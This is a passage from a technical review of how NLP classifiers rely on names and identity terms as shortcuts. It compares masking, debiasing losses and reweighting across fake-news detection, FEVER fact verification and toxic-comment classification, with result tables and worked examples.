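4. The training procedure combines the two into a probability that the item is fake, σ(α·r_P + (1 − α)·r_E), where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. Zhu and colleagues tried values of α in steps of 0.1 and found 0.8 the best.
5. Training minimises the error of this combined prediction plus 0.2 times the error of the entity-only model by itself. The second term, called an auxiliary loss, makes the entity-only model learn what the names predict.
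6. To label new items, engineers remove the entity-only model and use σ(r_P).

Suppose, with invented scores, that the training data contains a fake story about Trump. The entity-only model scores it −3 because nearly all the Trump items in the training data are real. The detector scores it +1 because of its sensational wording. The combined score is 0.8·1 + 0.2·(−3) = 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55 that the story is fake. The error, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, is 0.60. The detector alone would have given a probability of 0.73 and an error of 0.31.

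If the detector gives a true story about Trump a score of −1, its error alone would also be 0.31. But the entity-only model also scores the story as true, so the combined score is −1.4 and the error is only 0.22. The detector did equally well on both stories, but the fake one produces nearly three times the error. Training therefore concentrates on the story where the name is misleading, and the detector can reduce its error there by making better use of other signals, such as style or emotion.

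Nothing in this procedure stops the detector from using names. It still reads "Trump", and the training objective contains no penalty for reacting to it. The incentive is also weaker than the example suggests. Suppose that the name contributes s to the ideal combined score and the rest of the text contributes t. If the entity-only model has learned s, the detector has to make up the difference:

0.8·r_P + 0.2·s = s + t, and so r_P = s + 1.25·t

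The detector that minimises the training error thus keeps the full effect of the name and gives the other evidence a quarter more weight. Actual training may produce a different detector. For example, the entity-only model may learn the names first, which would leave less error for the detector to reduce by using them. A swap test could show how much the detector still relies on names, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

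### Results on later news

Zhu and colleagues split their data by date. For Weibo, they trained on 10,221 items from 2010 to 2017 and tested on 3,711 from 2018. For GossipCop, an English collection of celebrity news, they trained on 7,063 items from 2000 to 2017 and tested on 2,359 from 2018. They added ENDEF to five detectors and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives macro-F1 over the two labels, fake and real. Its last column gives the relative gain on ten months of 2021 data from the group's own online detection system.

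| Detector | Weibo, plain | Weibo, ENDEF | GossipCop, plain | GossipCop, ENDEF | Online, relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 0.7172 | 0.7318 | 0.7730 | 0.7842 | 2.56% |
| EANN | 0.7162 | 0.7370 | 0.7926 | 0.7937 | 0.57% |
| BERT | 0.7601 | 0.7714 | 0.7873 | 0.7969 | 0.60% |
| MDFEND | 0.7051 | 0.7313 | 0.7905 | 0.7970 | 2.57% |
| BERT-Emo | 0.7586 | 0.7731 | 0.7912 | 0.8010 | 0.68% |

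ENDEF raised BERT's macro-F1 from 0.7601 to 0.7714 on Weibo and from 0.7873 to 0.7969 on GossipCop. All five detectors improved on both datasets, including EANN, whose training already discourages it from memorising particular events. BERT's F1 on Weibo rose for both real and fake items, so it didn't improve simply by labelling more items as fake.

The gains were mostly smaller on GossipCop. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to length, because GossipCop articles average 606 words, compared with 120 for Weibo items, and so contain more evidence besides the names. But they cut every input to 170 tokens, so the detectors never processed most of a typical GossipCop article. Differences in how strongly the names are linked to the labels may matter more.

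The online data are closer to real use, with 30,977 real items and only 774 fake ones. Zhu and colleagues could not publish absolute scores for business reasons, so they reported relative gains. BERT's gain of 0.60% is less than 0.6 points in absolute terms. The F1 for fake items alone rose more, by 1.12% for BERT and 6.45% for BiGRU, a simpler recurrent network. EANN's accuracy fell by 0.77%, although its macro-F1 rose.

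These results don't show how much of the loss from the shift ENDEF recovered, because the paper doesn't report matching scores for a random split. It cites an earlier experiment in which existing methods lost about 10% when tested on a later period instead of a random split. If the loss was similar here, a gain of one point recovers only a small part of it. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) can measure the loss directly because it compares random splits with splits that run forwards in time, from old rumours to new ones, and backwards.

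The validation data also came from 2018, and Zhu and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training. An engineer at the end of 2017 would have had no labelled news from the following year. Using 2018 data to decide when to stop helps the plain detectors as well as those with ENDEF. But if the search for α used the same data, it gave ENDEF an additional advantage.

### Random masking inside ENDEF

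ENDEF combines a model-level method with data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the data. For each training item, it picks one of two augmentations. One deletes words or replaces them with [MASK], each with probability 0.1. The other does the same to entities. Masking an entity trains the detector to label the item without that name, and masking random words is a general way to reduce overfitting.

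Either kind of augmentation could raise the scores without an entity-only model. Zhu and colleagues don't report testing ENDEF without the augmentation, so the results don't show that the entity-only model alone produced the gain. The augmentation may account for most of it, as the copies with altered names did for MixDebias. Separating the effects would take at least two more runs for each detector, one with the augmentation alone and one with the entity-only model alone. The paper also has no baseline with every name masked, so its results don't show whether ENDEF does better than simply removing the names.

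### Full masking on a time split

Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, tested full masking on later data but did not compare it with a model-level method. They trained BERT on 3,508 fact-checked headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested it on 2,389 from 2016 to 2018. Besides deletion and typed placeholders, they tried replacing a person's name with the office or occupation listed in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. This replacement turns both Barack Obama in 2015 and Donald Trump in 2020 into "President of the United States".

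| Treatment of names | Accuracy on 2016–2018 headlines |
|---|---|
| All names kept | 63.9% |
| All names deleted | 65.9% |
| All names replaced with types | 63.9% |
| People replaced with roles, other names kept | 66.4% |
| People replaced with roles, other names deleted | 67.1% |
| People replaced with roles, other names replaced with types | 64.4% |

The best method gained 3.2 points, or about 76 headlines. On a random split of headlines from 2007 to 2015, every form of masking lowered accuracy, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. The names helped on headlines from the same period and tended to hurt on later ones, as expected from a shortcut.

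Typed placeholders made no difference on the later headlines. This can't be only because they were unfamiliar to BERT, since the role labels were new tokens too. Roles may do better because they keep relevant information that types discard, or because they replace an unstable shortcut with a more stable one. In the older headlines, 70% of occurrences of "president Barack" were in items labeled fake. In a collection of posts about COVID-19 from 2020, all occurrences of "president Trump" were. A single role label for both presidents would therefore be associated with "fake" in both collections, and this shortcut would fail as soon as most stories about a president were true.

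Role labels also depend on Wikidata giving the right role. In one example, a post from 2020 mentions "PM Modi", and the program replaces Modi's name with "Chief Minister of Gujarat", an office he had left in 2014.

Entity types are more stable over time than individual names. *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation* (Schlicht, 2025) ranked the entities in 23,786 claims checked by PolitiFact by how often they occurred. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the similarity between the rankings for 2010–2014 and 2020–2024 was 0.23 for false claims and 0.24 for accurate ones. For entity types, it was 0.81 in both cases. Much of this difference arises because there are only 18 types but more than 14,000 different entities. The similarity score also reflects only how often entities occur, not whether they are associated with falsehood. People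 and organisations were more common in false claims, and percentages and dates in accurate ones, but these differences were smaller than those between individual names. Typed placeholders therefore keep a fairly steady but weak cue.

Typed masking has produced much larger gains when the test data come from another collection. In *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025) trained a RoBERTa-based model on each of three sets of posts about COVID-19 and tested it on the other two. Masking raised the F1 score in five of the six tests, in one case from 26.1 to 66.3. The original score of 26.1 was lower than the model would have scored by always giving the same answer, so the model was probably relying on cues that indicated the opposite label in the new data. But names may account for little of the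 gain, because the researchers also removed links, hashtags, emoticons and user names, and they report scores on the other collections only for all the changes together.

### A name that never reverses

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a widely used collection in which all 21,417 real articles come from the news agency Reuters and the 23,481 fake ones come from other outlets. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a model can label almost every article correctly from that name alone. This shortcut works throughout the collection, so a test on later data cannot reveal it.

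Removing the news agency's name did not solve the problem. When Verma deleted it, along with duplicate articles and topic labels, the F1 of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 words with the highest weights still left F1 at 0.926. The agency's house style was a proxy for its name and was spread over too many words for masking to remove.

Performance hardly dropped on later articles from the same collection, because the sources of real and fake news stayed the same. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, the classifier and two other models trained on the Reuters data were barely better than chance at ranking fake claims above real ones. The length and subject of the claims may explain part of that failure. Still, the comparison shows that a model can perform well on later articles while relying on a shortcut, even after the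 original name is gone.

### Later methods and large language models

No published study appears to compare full masking with ENDEF, or with another model-level method aimed at names, on the same time split of fake news. The closest substitute is *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, which compares the two remedies in relation extraction and reading comprehension, using artificially replaced names. Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on fake news deals with style instead.

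*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) used a language model to rewrite news items so that features such as tone or word choice went with one label in training and the other in testing. When the cue was whether the wording was simple or complex, BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 78.1% on the original texts to 7.0%. Three debiasing methods helped little, scoring 6.8% to 16.1%. The accuracy of two large language models not trained on the task changed by less than two points, but it was only 53.9% and 58.8% on the original texts.

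Wan and colleagues improved the trained detectors by adding paraphrases, factual summaries and versions with neutral sentiment to the training data. For style, changing the text helped more than existing model-level methods. This result may not carry over to names, which a program can find and mask one by one.

*MANTIS* (2026) uses a time split, with the newest 20% of PolitiFact and GossipCop items as test data. It generates six rewrites of each training item, varying style, emotion and framing, and trains the detector on the original and whichever rewrite the detector currently handles worst. On GossipCop, rewriting overturned 5.06% of the detector's correct answers, against 8.61% for the best earlier method. The rewrites are meant to preserve the claim, which generally means keeping its names, so a detector that relied entirely on names could do well on the rewriting test.

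*FactGuard* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also aims to reduce the influence of style. A large language model extracts each article's topic and main content and comments on whether the story conflicts with common sense. A smaller model then judges the article from this material and the original text. The method outperformed earlier ones on GossipCop and the Chinese dataset Weibo21. It doesn't remedy shortcuts based on names, because the smaller model still reads the names in the original text.

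A time split is only valid for a large language model if the test news is more recent than the model's training data. Otherwise the training data may already include how the story turned out, which financial researchers call look-ahead bias. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by collecting new events every month. Its first release has 4,392 claims about 737 events from November 2025, and models must classify each claim as real, fake or ambiguous from the evidence supplied.

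Xu and colleagues also run a swap test, in which they replace the names in the claim, the background and the evidence with fictional ones, so that "Trump" becomes "Wannetta", and count how many verdicts change. Their summary measure multiplies the share of changed verdicts by the fall in the model's score. If the swap corrects as many verdicts as it makes wrong, accuracy doesn't change and the accuracy-based measure is zero, even if many verdicts depended on the names. The share of changed verdicts is therefore a better measure of how much a model relies on names, although some verdicts may change because the replacement has made the text less natural.

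## Fact verification: replacing names, reweighting examples and training on masked copies

In fact verification, a model receives a claim and a piece of evidence and classifies whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The answer should come from comparing the two texts, so it matters whether both are about the same person, but not who that person is. A fake news detector often has only the news item, so a person's name may be useful there.

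Most research on this question uses the FEVER dataset (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, *FEVER*, 2018). Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims from sentences in Wikipedia and altered many of them, for example by negating them or swapping one entity for another. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". They were told to ignore what they already knew. Evidence that Shakira is a Colombian singer, for instance, does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because she could have two citizenships.

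FEVER contains at least two kinds of shortcut. Some descriptions of people happen to appear mostly with one label. For example, Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, found that 31 of the 34 claims containing "American author" had the same label. Negations tend to appear with the "refuted" label because most annotators had trouble negating a claim except by adding "not", and adding "not" to a true claim usually makes it false. Research on masking has mostly dealt with names, while research on model-level debiasing has mostly dealt with negation.

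### Replacing names while keeping track of them

Suntwal and colleagues replace words with labels for their class, a method called delexicalisation. They first compared a model trained on FEVER with one trained on data from the Fake News Challenge (FNC), which pairs 300 claims with about 2,600 news articles. On FEVER examples that only the FNC-trained model got wrong, the words it gave unusual attention to were mostly nouns, and 43% of the noun phrases were named entities. This finding made names a reasonable target for replacement, although attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines a prediction.

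The researchers then used a recogniser to find names and numerical expressions, such as dates, and replaced each one with a typed or numbered placeholder. In the claim "With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service", the airline's typed placeholder is "organization" and its numbered placeholder is "organization-c1", where "c" means that the name occurs in the claim. If the name occurs again in the evidence, it gets the same placeholder. A date that occurs only in the evidence becomes "date-e1".

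The numbering restarts with each pair of texts, so "organization-c1" can't become a new name for Singapore Airlines. A model can still detect whether both texts mention the same airline if the recogniser finds both mentions. Here, it found "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the masked texts no longer showed that they were about the same aircraft.

New placeholders probably hurt RoBERTa in relation extraction partly because their embeddings were initialized randomly. Suntwal and colleagues instead initialized each placeholder's embedding near that of the ordinary word for its entity type, such as "person". They also tried a more drastic version that replaced many nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad classes, so that "entered" became "motion".

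The table gives results for decomposable attention, a small network that compares the words of two texts. The scores for the original text come from a follow-up paper by Panenghat, Suntwal and colleagues (2020), *Towards the Necessity for Debiasing Natural Language Inference Datasets*. Each arrow points from training data to test data.

| Treatment of the text | FEVER → FEVER | FNC → FNC | FEVER → FNC | FNC → FEVER |
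|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% | 69.0% | 48.9% | 41.2% |
| Names deleted | 75.3% | 66.5% | 40.2% | 33.3% |
| Typed placeholders | 76.2% | 69.4% | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Numbered placeholders | 82.3% | 65.9% | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| Numbered placeholders and word classes | 75.3% | 45.5% | 46.7% | 51.8% |

These results make a good case for masking. Numbered placeholders lowered scores by 1.1 points on FEVER and 3.1 on FNC, but raised them by 4.7 and 5.3 points when the model was tested on the other dataset. When word classes were added, the gain from FNC to FEVER was 10.6 points. The test data were existing texts with their original names, so the gains were not built into the test, as they can be in a swap test. Masking is also easy to apply, because it changes only the text and works with any model.

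Most of the benefit depends on numbering the placeholders. Typed placeholders without numbers did worse than the original text in both transfers, and numbering them added 7.3 and 10.8 points. Deleting names left the FNC-trained model at 33.3% on FEVER, the same score it would have got by giving every claim the same label.

Numbered placeholders hide the names and also mark which names the two texts share. The marks alone might explain the gain over the original text, since the model no longer has to learn how to match names. A run that kept the names and added the same marks would separate the two effects, but Suntwal and colleagues don't report one. In relation extraction, a similar comparison showed that BERT's small gain from typed placeholders came from the added types, not from hiding the names.

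Panenghat and colleagues looked at individual errors that masking had corrected. One claim was that Trump had fired Comey over the handling of Clinton's emails. The model trained on the original text wrongly answered "agree", the label that accompanied "Clinton" 63% of the time. This fits a shortcut based on the name. But the model also wrongly answered "agree" to a claim about the U.S., and the link between name and label can't explain that error, because "U.S." accompanied the correct label, "discuss", 82% of the time.

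They also found that placeholders can become cues. The label was "agree" for 55% of the training examples, but for 62% of the occurrences of the placeholder for the first person named in a claim. This cue is much weaker than "American author", but it occurs far more often.

### Learning from a model that reads the names

Masking can hide facts that determine the answer. Suppose the evidence says a woman was born in Lyon. That evidence supports the claim that she was born in Europe and refutes the claim that she was born in Asia. With numbered placeholders, both claims become "person-c1 was born in location-c1", and the evidence becomes "person-c1 was born in location-e1". Because the model sees the same input in both cases, it can't label both claims correctly.

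Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021), in *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification*, try to preserve some of this information by training two BERT models together. A "teacher" reads the original text x, and a "student" reads the masked version x′. The training objective has three parts, shown here without any weights:

error of the teacher on x + error of the student on x′ + (teacher's scores − student's scores)²

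The last part penalises the student for scoring the labels differently from the teacher. After training, the student works alone.

| BERT | FEVER → FEVER | FNC → FNC | FEVER → FNC | FNC → FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 94.2% | 96.4% | 68.9% | 73.2% |
| Masked text, no teacher | 92.0% | 96.2% | 54.3% | 63.0% |
| Masked text, with teacher | 89.4% | 98.9% | 73.1% | 74.6% |

Without the teacher, masking lowered BERT's scores on the other dataset by 15 and 10 points, whereas it had raised the smaller network's. One possible reason is that BERT learned a lot about names in pretraining, so it loses more when they are masked. The BERT experiments also used placeholders with narrower types, such as "author", which gave the recogniser more chances to make mistakes. The paper lists two further results for BERT on masked text, but these are almost certainly not BERT's, because they match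 the smaller network's 2019 scores to two decimal places.

Adding the teacher more than made up for the loss. Compared with BERT trained on the original text, the student scored 4.2 points higher when trained on FEVER and tested on FNC, and 1.4 points higher in the other direction. However, about 73% of all FNC pairs are labeled "unrelated", so a model that always gave that answer would be about as accurate as the student, which scored 73.1%. Mithun and colleagues don't break the score down by label, so it's unclear whether the student got better at distinguishing agreement from disagreement.

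The same three researchers then asked how much to mask. In *Students Who Study Together Learn Better* (2021), they trained four students together, one on the original text and the other three on masked copies whose placeholders varied in how specific they were. Each student learned from the labels and from the other students' predictions, and the researchers kept the best one. For one version of BERT trained on FEVER, this raised accuracy on FNC from 66.7% to 75.4% but lowered accuracy on FEVER itself from 90.9% to 84.9%.

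The student that read numbered placeholders usually performed best after training on FNC, while the student that read the original text performed best after training on FEVER. With FEVER, masked text helped during training, but the finished model still received the names, as with MixDebias in relation extraction. The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to memorise names from FNC because its training set is smaller.

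### When the claim gives the answer away

Masking names leaves phrases such as "did not" in the text. To measure how well the claim alone predicts the label, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on claims without evidence. Its accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This claim-only model is a bias-only model in which the suspected cue is half of the input. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a similar 61.5% for RoBERTa with claims alone, and 88.9% with evidence added.

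Some of the claim-only score could come from facts about the world learned in pretraining. Schuster and colleagues tested this with a simpler network, which scored 57.3% with pretrained word embeddings and 54.1% with random ones, so most of the score must come from patterns in FEVER. In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" and 90% of occurrences of "yet to" were in refuted claims.

They then built a challenge set in which the claim gives nothing away. For each chosen pair from FEVER, they wrote a second claim and second evidence that state a contrary fact, and combined the two claims with the two pieces of evidence:

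| | Evidence: Tim Roth is English | Evidence: Tim Roth is American |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supports | Refutes |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refutes | Supports |

The symmetric test set has 956 pairs. Every claim appears once with each label, so a model that reads only claims, or one that relies on the name "Tim Roth", can score no more than 50%. BERT's accuracy was 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

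Not all of this drop comes from patterns in FEVER. Tim Roth is English, so a model that uses this fact from pretraining may wrongly reject evidence that he is American. Schuster and colleagues intend the test to penalise this behaviour, because a fact checker should follow the evidence, which can change. For example, "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019.

This makes the symmetric set a suitable test for masking too. Placeholders would hide Roth's identity, and with it the remembered fact, but would leave "did not" in place. Neither Suntwal and colleagues nor Mithun and colleagues report scores on the symmetric set.

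### Changing the weight of examples

Schuster and colleagues also propose a remedy that reweights the training examples. The weights come from counts of phrases in the claims, not from the claim-only model. Each training example i has a weight 1 + α_i, where α_i is positive. For a phrase j and a label c, the bias is the label's share of the total weight:

b(j, c) = weight of examples with phrase j and label c / weight of all examples with phrase j

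The method chooses the α values that minimise

Σ_j max_c b(j, c) + λ‖α‖

The first term is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the labels. The second keeps the extra weights small. Training then multiplies each example's error by its weight.

Because a claim contains many phrases, the method has to find all the weights together. With a single phrase, it would only need to give more weight to the examples with the rarer labels, like the negative Varga reviews. On FEVER, reweighting reduced the share of "refuted" labels among claims containing "did not" from 0.83 to 0.35. The phrases include names, so the same procedure can weaken the link between a phrase such as "American author" and a label without a named-entity recogniser.

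A product of experts can use the claim-only model as its bias-only model. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) applies this method to FEVER. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the claim-only model with a very small BERT that reads both the claim and the evidence, so nobody has to identify the cue in advance. The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after each remedy.

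| Remedy | Ordinary FEVER data | Symmetric test set |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by phrase counts | 86.2% → 84.6% | 58.3% → 61.6% |
| Product of experts with a claim-only model | 86.0% → 84.5% | 56.5% → 66.3% |
| Product of experts with a small BERT | 85.6% → 82.0% | 55.1% → 60.0% |

The claim-only model produced the largest gain, 9.8 points, with a loss of 1.5 points on ordinary data. It can detect any pattern in the claim, while phrase counts miss combinations of words that are far apart. The small BERT produced half the gain and a larger loss. But the claim-only model matches the test unusually well, because the symmetric set removes exactly the information that this model uses, so the gain doesn't show that the method would help with other shortcuts.

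### Masks over weights

In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) mask the model's weights instead of the text. They start with a BERT model already trained on FEVER, freeze its weights, and train a score for each one. They set a weight to zero if its score falls below a threshold. The loss used to train the scores gives less importance to examples a weak model already finds easy. The weak model is either a BERT trained on only 500 examples or a two-layer BERT.

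This method made little difference on FEVER. The unpruned model scored 64.1% on the symmetric set, and the two pruned ones scored 64.9% and 63.4%. Retraining all the weights with the same kind of weak model did slightly better, at 65.1% and 65.8%. These scores come from a newer version of the symmetric set on which plain BERT does better, so they can't be compared with those in the table above.

Pruning was more successful on natural language inference. It raised the accuracy of a model trained on MNLI from 62.0% to 68.7% on HANS, a challenge set for the word-overlap shortcut. But on examples where negation suggests the wrong label, the same mask lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 75.6%. The only mask that raised accuracy on these examples, to 79.0%, was made with a weak model that had read just the second sentence of each pair. The choice of weak model affects which shortcut the pruning removes.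 An advantage of the method is that engineers can turn a mask off and recover the original model.

### Training on masked copies

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, combine masking with a change to the training loss. DBR, short for divergence-based regularisation, masks suspicious words in a copy of each example and trains the model to give the same prediction for the copy and the original. The finished model reads unmasked text. The method works as follows:

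1. Train a BERT model in the usual way.
2. For each training example, find the three tokens with the greatest influence on the model's score for the correct label. The method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank input, moves towards the real one in small steps, and adds up each token's effect along the way.
3. Train a small bias-only model that receives only these three tokens. The more unequal its probabilities for the labels, the higher the example's "shortcut degree", which ranges from 0 to 1.
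4. In each round of training, make a copy of the example and mask the three tokens with a probability equal to the shortcut degree. This is soft masking. Hard masking always masks them.
5. Train a new model on the loss L = CE + λ·JSD.

CE is the usual error on the original text. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the predictions for the original, p, and the copy, q, are. With m as the average of p and q,

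JSD(p, q) = ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ_k p(k)·log(p(k)/m(k)).

JSD is zero when the two predictions are identical. For FEVER, its weight λ is 3. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two labels, and that a model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.5 when "did not" is masked. If "refuted" is correct, CE is 0.11 and JSD is 0.10, so the penalty adds about 0.31 to the loss. The model can reduce its loss by relying less on "did not" and more on the evidence.

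The results on FEVER include both versions of the symmetric set. DCT is an earlier model-level method.

| Method | Ordinary data | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 85.6% | 55.1% | 63.1% |
| DBR, hard masking | 85.4% | 55.1% | 64.9% |
| DBR, soft masking | 86.4% | 59.2% | 66.4% |
| DCT | 87.1% | 63.3% | 68.4% |

Soft masking raised accuracy by 4.1 and 3.3 points on the symmetric sets without lowering it on ordinary data, but DCT did better on all three tests. On natural language inference, DBR raised BERT's score on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6%, with no change on ordinary data. It also raised BERT's score on PAWS, a challenge set for recognising paraphrases, from 33.5% to 41.8%. Two earlier methods reached about 57% on PAWS but lost more accuracy on ordinary data.

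DBR can also treat a name as a shortcut without a named-entity recogniser, though the evidence here is a single MNLI example. The example begins "sweeney we are flying low", and the plain model gave the name most of the weight and chose the wrong label. The DBR model spread its attention over more words and answered correctly.

The method's weak point is how it chooses which tokens to mask. Integrated gradients finds words that influence the prediction, but those may be the words that should influence it. Li and colleagues give the example of "excellent" in a film review, and introduce soft masking partly to protect such words. But a bias-only model given "excellent" would confidently predict a positive review, so the word would have a high shortcut degree and be among the most likely to be masked.

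*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020), an earlier method, also trains on masked copies. It selects keywords by the attention they receive and adds two terms to the loss. The first trains the model to predict masked keywords from the rest of the text. The second penalises confident predictions when part of the context is removed. A model that recognises texts about Apple by the company's name, for instance, must also learn to recognise them from other words.

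When Moon and colleagues trained a sentiment model on food reviews and tested it on film reviews, MASKER reduced the drop in accuracy from 19.2 to 10.9 points. Adding masked texts to the training data did worse than training the model to guess the missing words. But guessing masked names teaches the model to infer a name from its proxies, which is undesirable if the name itself is misleading.

### Deciding what to mask

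DBR and MASKER assume that a word with a strong influence is suspect. *UNMASK*, the 2026 paper by Ravuru and Srivastava mentioned earlier, tests this separately for each cue:

1. A large language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that is true or false for any text. An example is "the second sentence contains a negation".
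2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. On MNLI, 625 proposals became 10 after this step and the removal of duplicates.
3. The researchers check whether the model predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong.
4. In the editing test described earlier, one language model removes the pattern and another checks the edit. If the model's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the pattern counts as a shortcut that the model uses.

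In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

The pattern with the strongest association with a label, which combines words such as "always" in the first sentence with words such as "never" in the second, failed the last step. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing some of the patterns that passed did. It probably failed because there were too few examples for a significant result, so the model may still use it.

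The test treats words such as "excellent" differently from DBR. In each of two collections of film reviews, the statistical step selected ten patterns, all made up of words such as "terrible" and "superb". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and none counted as a shortcut. Removing them while preserving the opinion changed the predictions by less than one point on average, because the model could infer the opinion from the other words.

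For the patterns that pass, the same code sorts the training examples into groups by label and by whether the pattern is present. Existing debiasing methods can then balance these groups. On MNLI, the best of them combined a product of experts with reweighting and raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points for BERT, to 65.0%, and by 4.1 points for RoBERTa. Editing the patterns out of BERT's activations did not work, and lowered accuracy on ordinary data by about 15 points. Retraining only the last layer did no better on MNLI, but was the best method on a collection of online comments.

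Ravuru and Srivastava did not test FEVER, and their method would probably miss most of its name-based shortcuts. The method looks for patterns in a sample of 5,000 examples. A phrase as rare as "American author", which occurs 34 times in FEVER, would appear in that sample about once, too rarely for any statistical test. A broader pattern such as "the claim contains a person's name" would be common enough, but different names go with different labels, so their effects would largely cancel out. A named-entity recogniser doesn't have this problem, because it finds names without using any link between names and labels.

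## Toxic comments: why removing identity terms can lower accuracy

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments. These classifiers often treat words for groups of people, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Chinese", as evidence of abuse. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa, which a BERT model classified as hate speech because it contains the word "black".

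Who a claim is about rarely matters in fact verification. But the group named in a comment may be part of what makes it toxic, so masking the identity term can remove evidence as well as a shortcut.

### How identity terms become cues

Hate speech is rare in a random sample of comments, so researchers search for keywords or collect posts from forums with a lot of hate speech. Both practices produce data in which identity terms appear mostly in hostile posts. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) names two other causes, missing context and annotators' leanings. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) points out that avoiding keyword searches reduces the problem but doesn't end it. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) chose four datasets whose creators had avoided such searches. The ten tokens most closely linked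 to hate across the four still included "white", "black", "jews" and "women".

A named-entity recogniser finds only some identity terms. Many recognisers have a type for nationalities, religions and political groups, so they tag "Chinese" and "Muslim" but not "gay", "black" or "woman". Researchers therefore use word lists. Kennedy and colleagues took 25 terms from the words with the highest weights in a simple classifier. Ramponi and Tonelli had two annotators sort the 200 most predictive tokens, which gave them 40 identity terms. Their list includes "white", "brown" and "guy", so it also matches words in phrases such as "white wine" and "brown bread".

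Identity terms are common, so a statistical search can find them too. Ravuru and Srivastava's method would miss most rare names in FEVER. But in CivilComments, a collection of comments from news sites, it found patterns for six of the eight annotated identity groups, missing only "male" and "female".

### Three reasons why removal can cost accuracy

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) give three reasons why removing spurious features can lower accuracy, two from earlier work and one of their own.

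1. The remaining features may be too weak. "Women belong in the kitchen" is an insult and "Men belong in the kitchen" usually isn't, but a generic placeholder makes them identical. Researchers have measured the same kind of information loss in financial text.
2. Removal may damage the remaining features. Deleting a word breaks the grammar around it, and editing a model's activations to hide a group can also erase other information that correlates with the group.
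3. Removal may change which solution the learner prefers. Many different rules usually fit the same training data, and the training procedure settles on one of them. Without the cue, it may settle on a worse one.

Khani and Liang use a linear model to show that the third reason can apply even when the remaining features determine the label perfectly and removal leaves them intact.

### How a cue can make up for missing data

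Suppose a model predicts a number y from two features, z1 and z2. The true rule is y = 2·z1 + 2·z2, so the true weights are [2, 2]. There is also a cue, s = z1 + α·z2, which adds no information to the two features. The only training example has z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training yields the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, because gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards that solution in such models.

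- **Without the cue,** the weight on z1 has to be 2. Nothing in the data calls for a weight on z2, so it stays at 0, and the model learns [2, 0].
- **With the cue,** the model can split the work, with a weight of 1 on z1 and 1 on s. The sum of squares is then 2 instead of 4, so the learner prefers this solution. The prediction is z1 + s = 2·z1 + α·z2, and the model behaves as if it had learned [2, α].

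Both models have the right weight for z1. For z2, the model without the cue is off by 2 and the model with it is off by |α − 2|. Removing the cue therefore hurts when |α − 2| is below 2, which means when α lies between 0 and 4. For a new example with z1 = z2 = 1, where the right answer is 4, the predictions are:

| α | With the cue | Without the cue | Effect of removal on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
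| 3 | 5 | 2 | Rises from 1 to 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | Falls from 3 to 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | Falls from 3 to 2 |

In a toxicity classifier, z2 might be an insult usually aimed at gay people that doesn't appear in the labelled comments. A model that links "gay" with toxicity will catch many comments containing the insult because they also contain "gay", even though that word isn't itself toxic. Removing the word leaves the model with no basis for flagging them.

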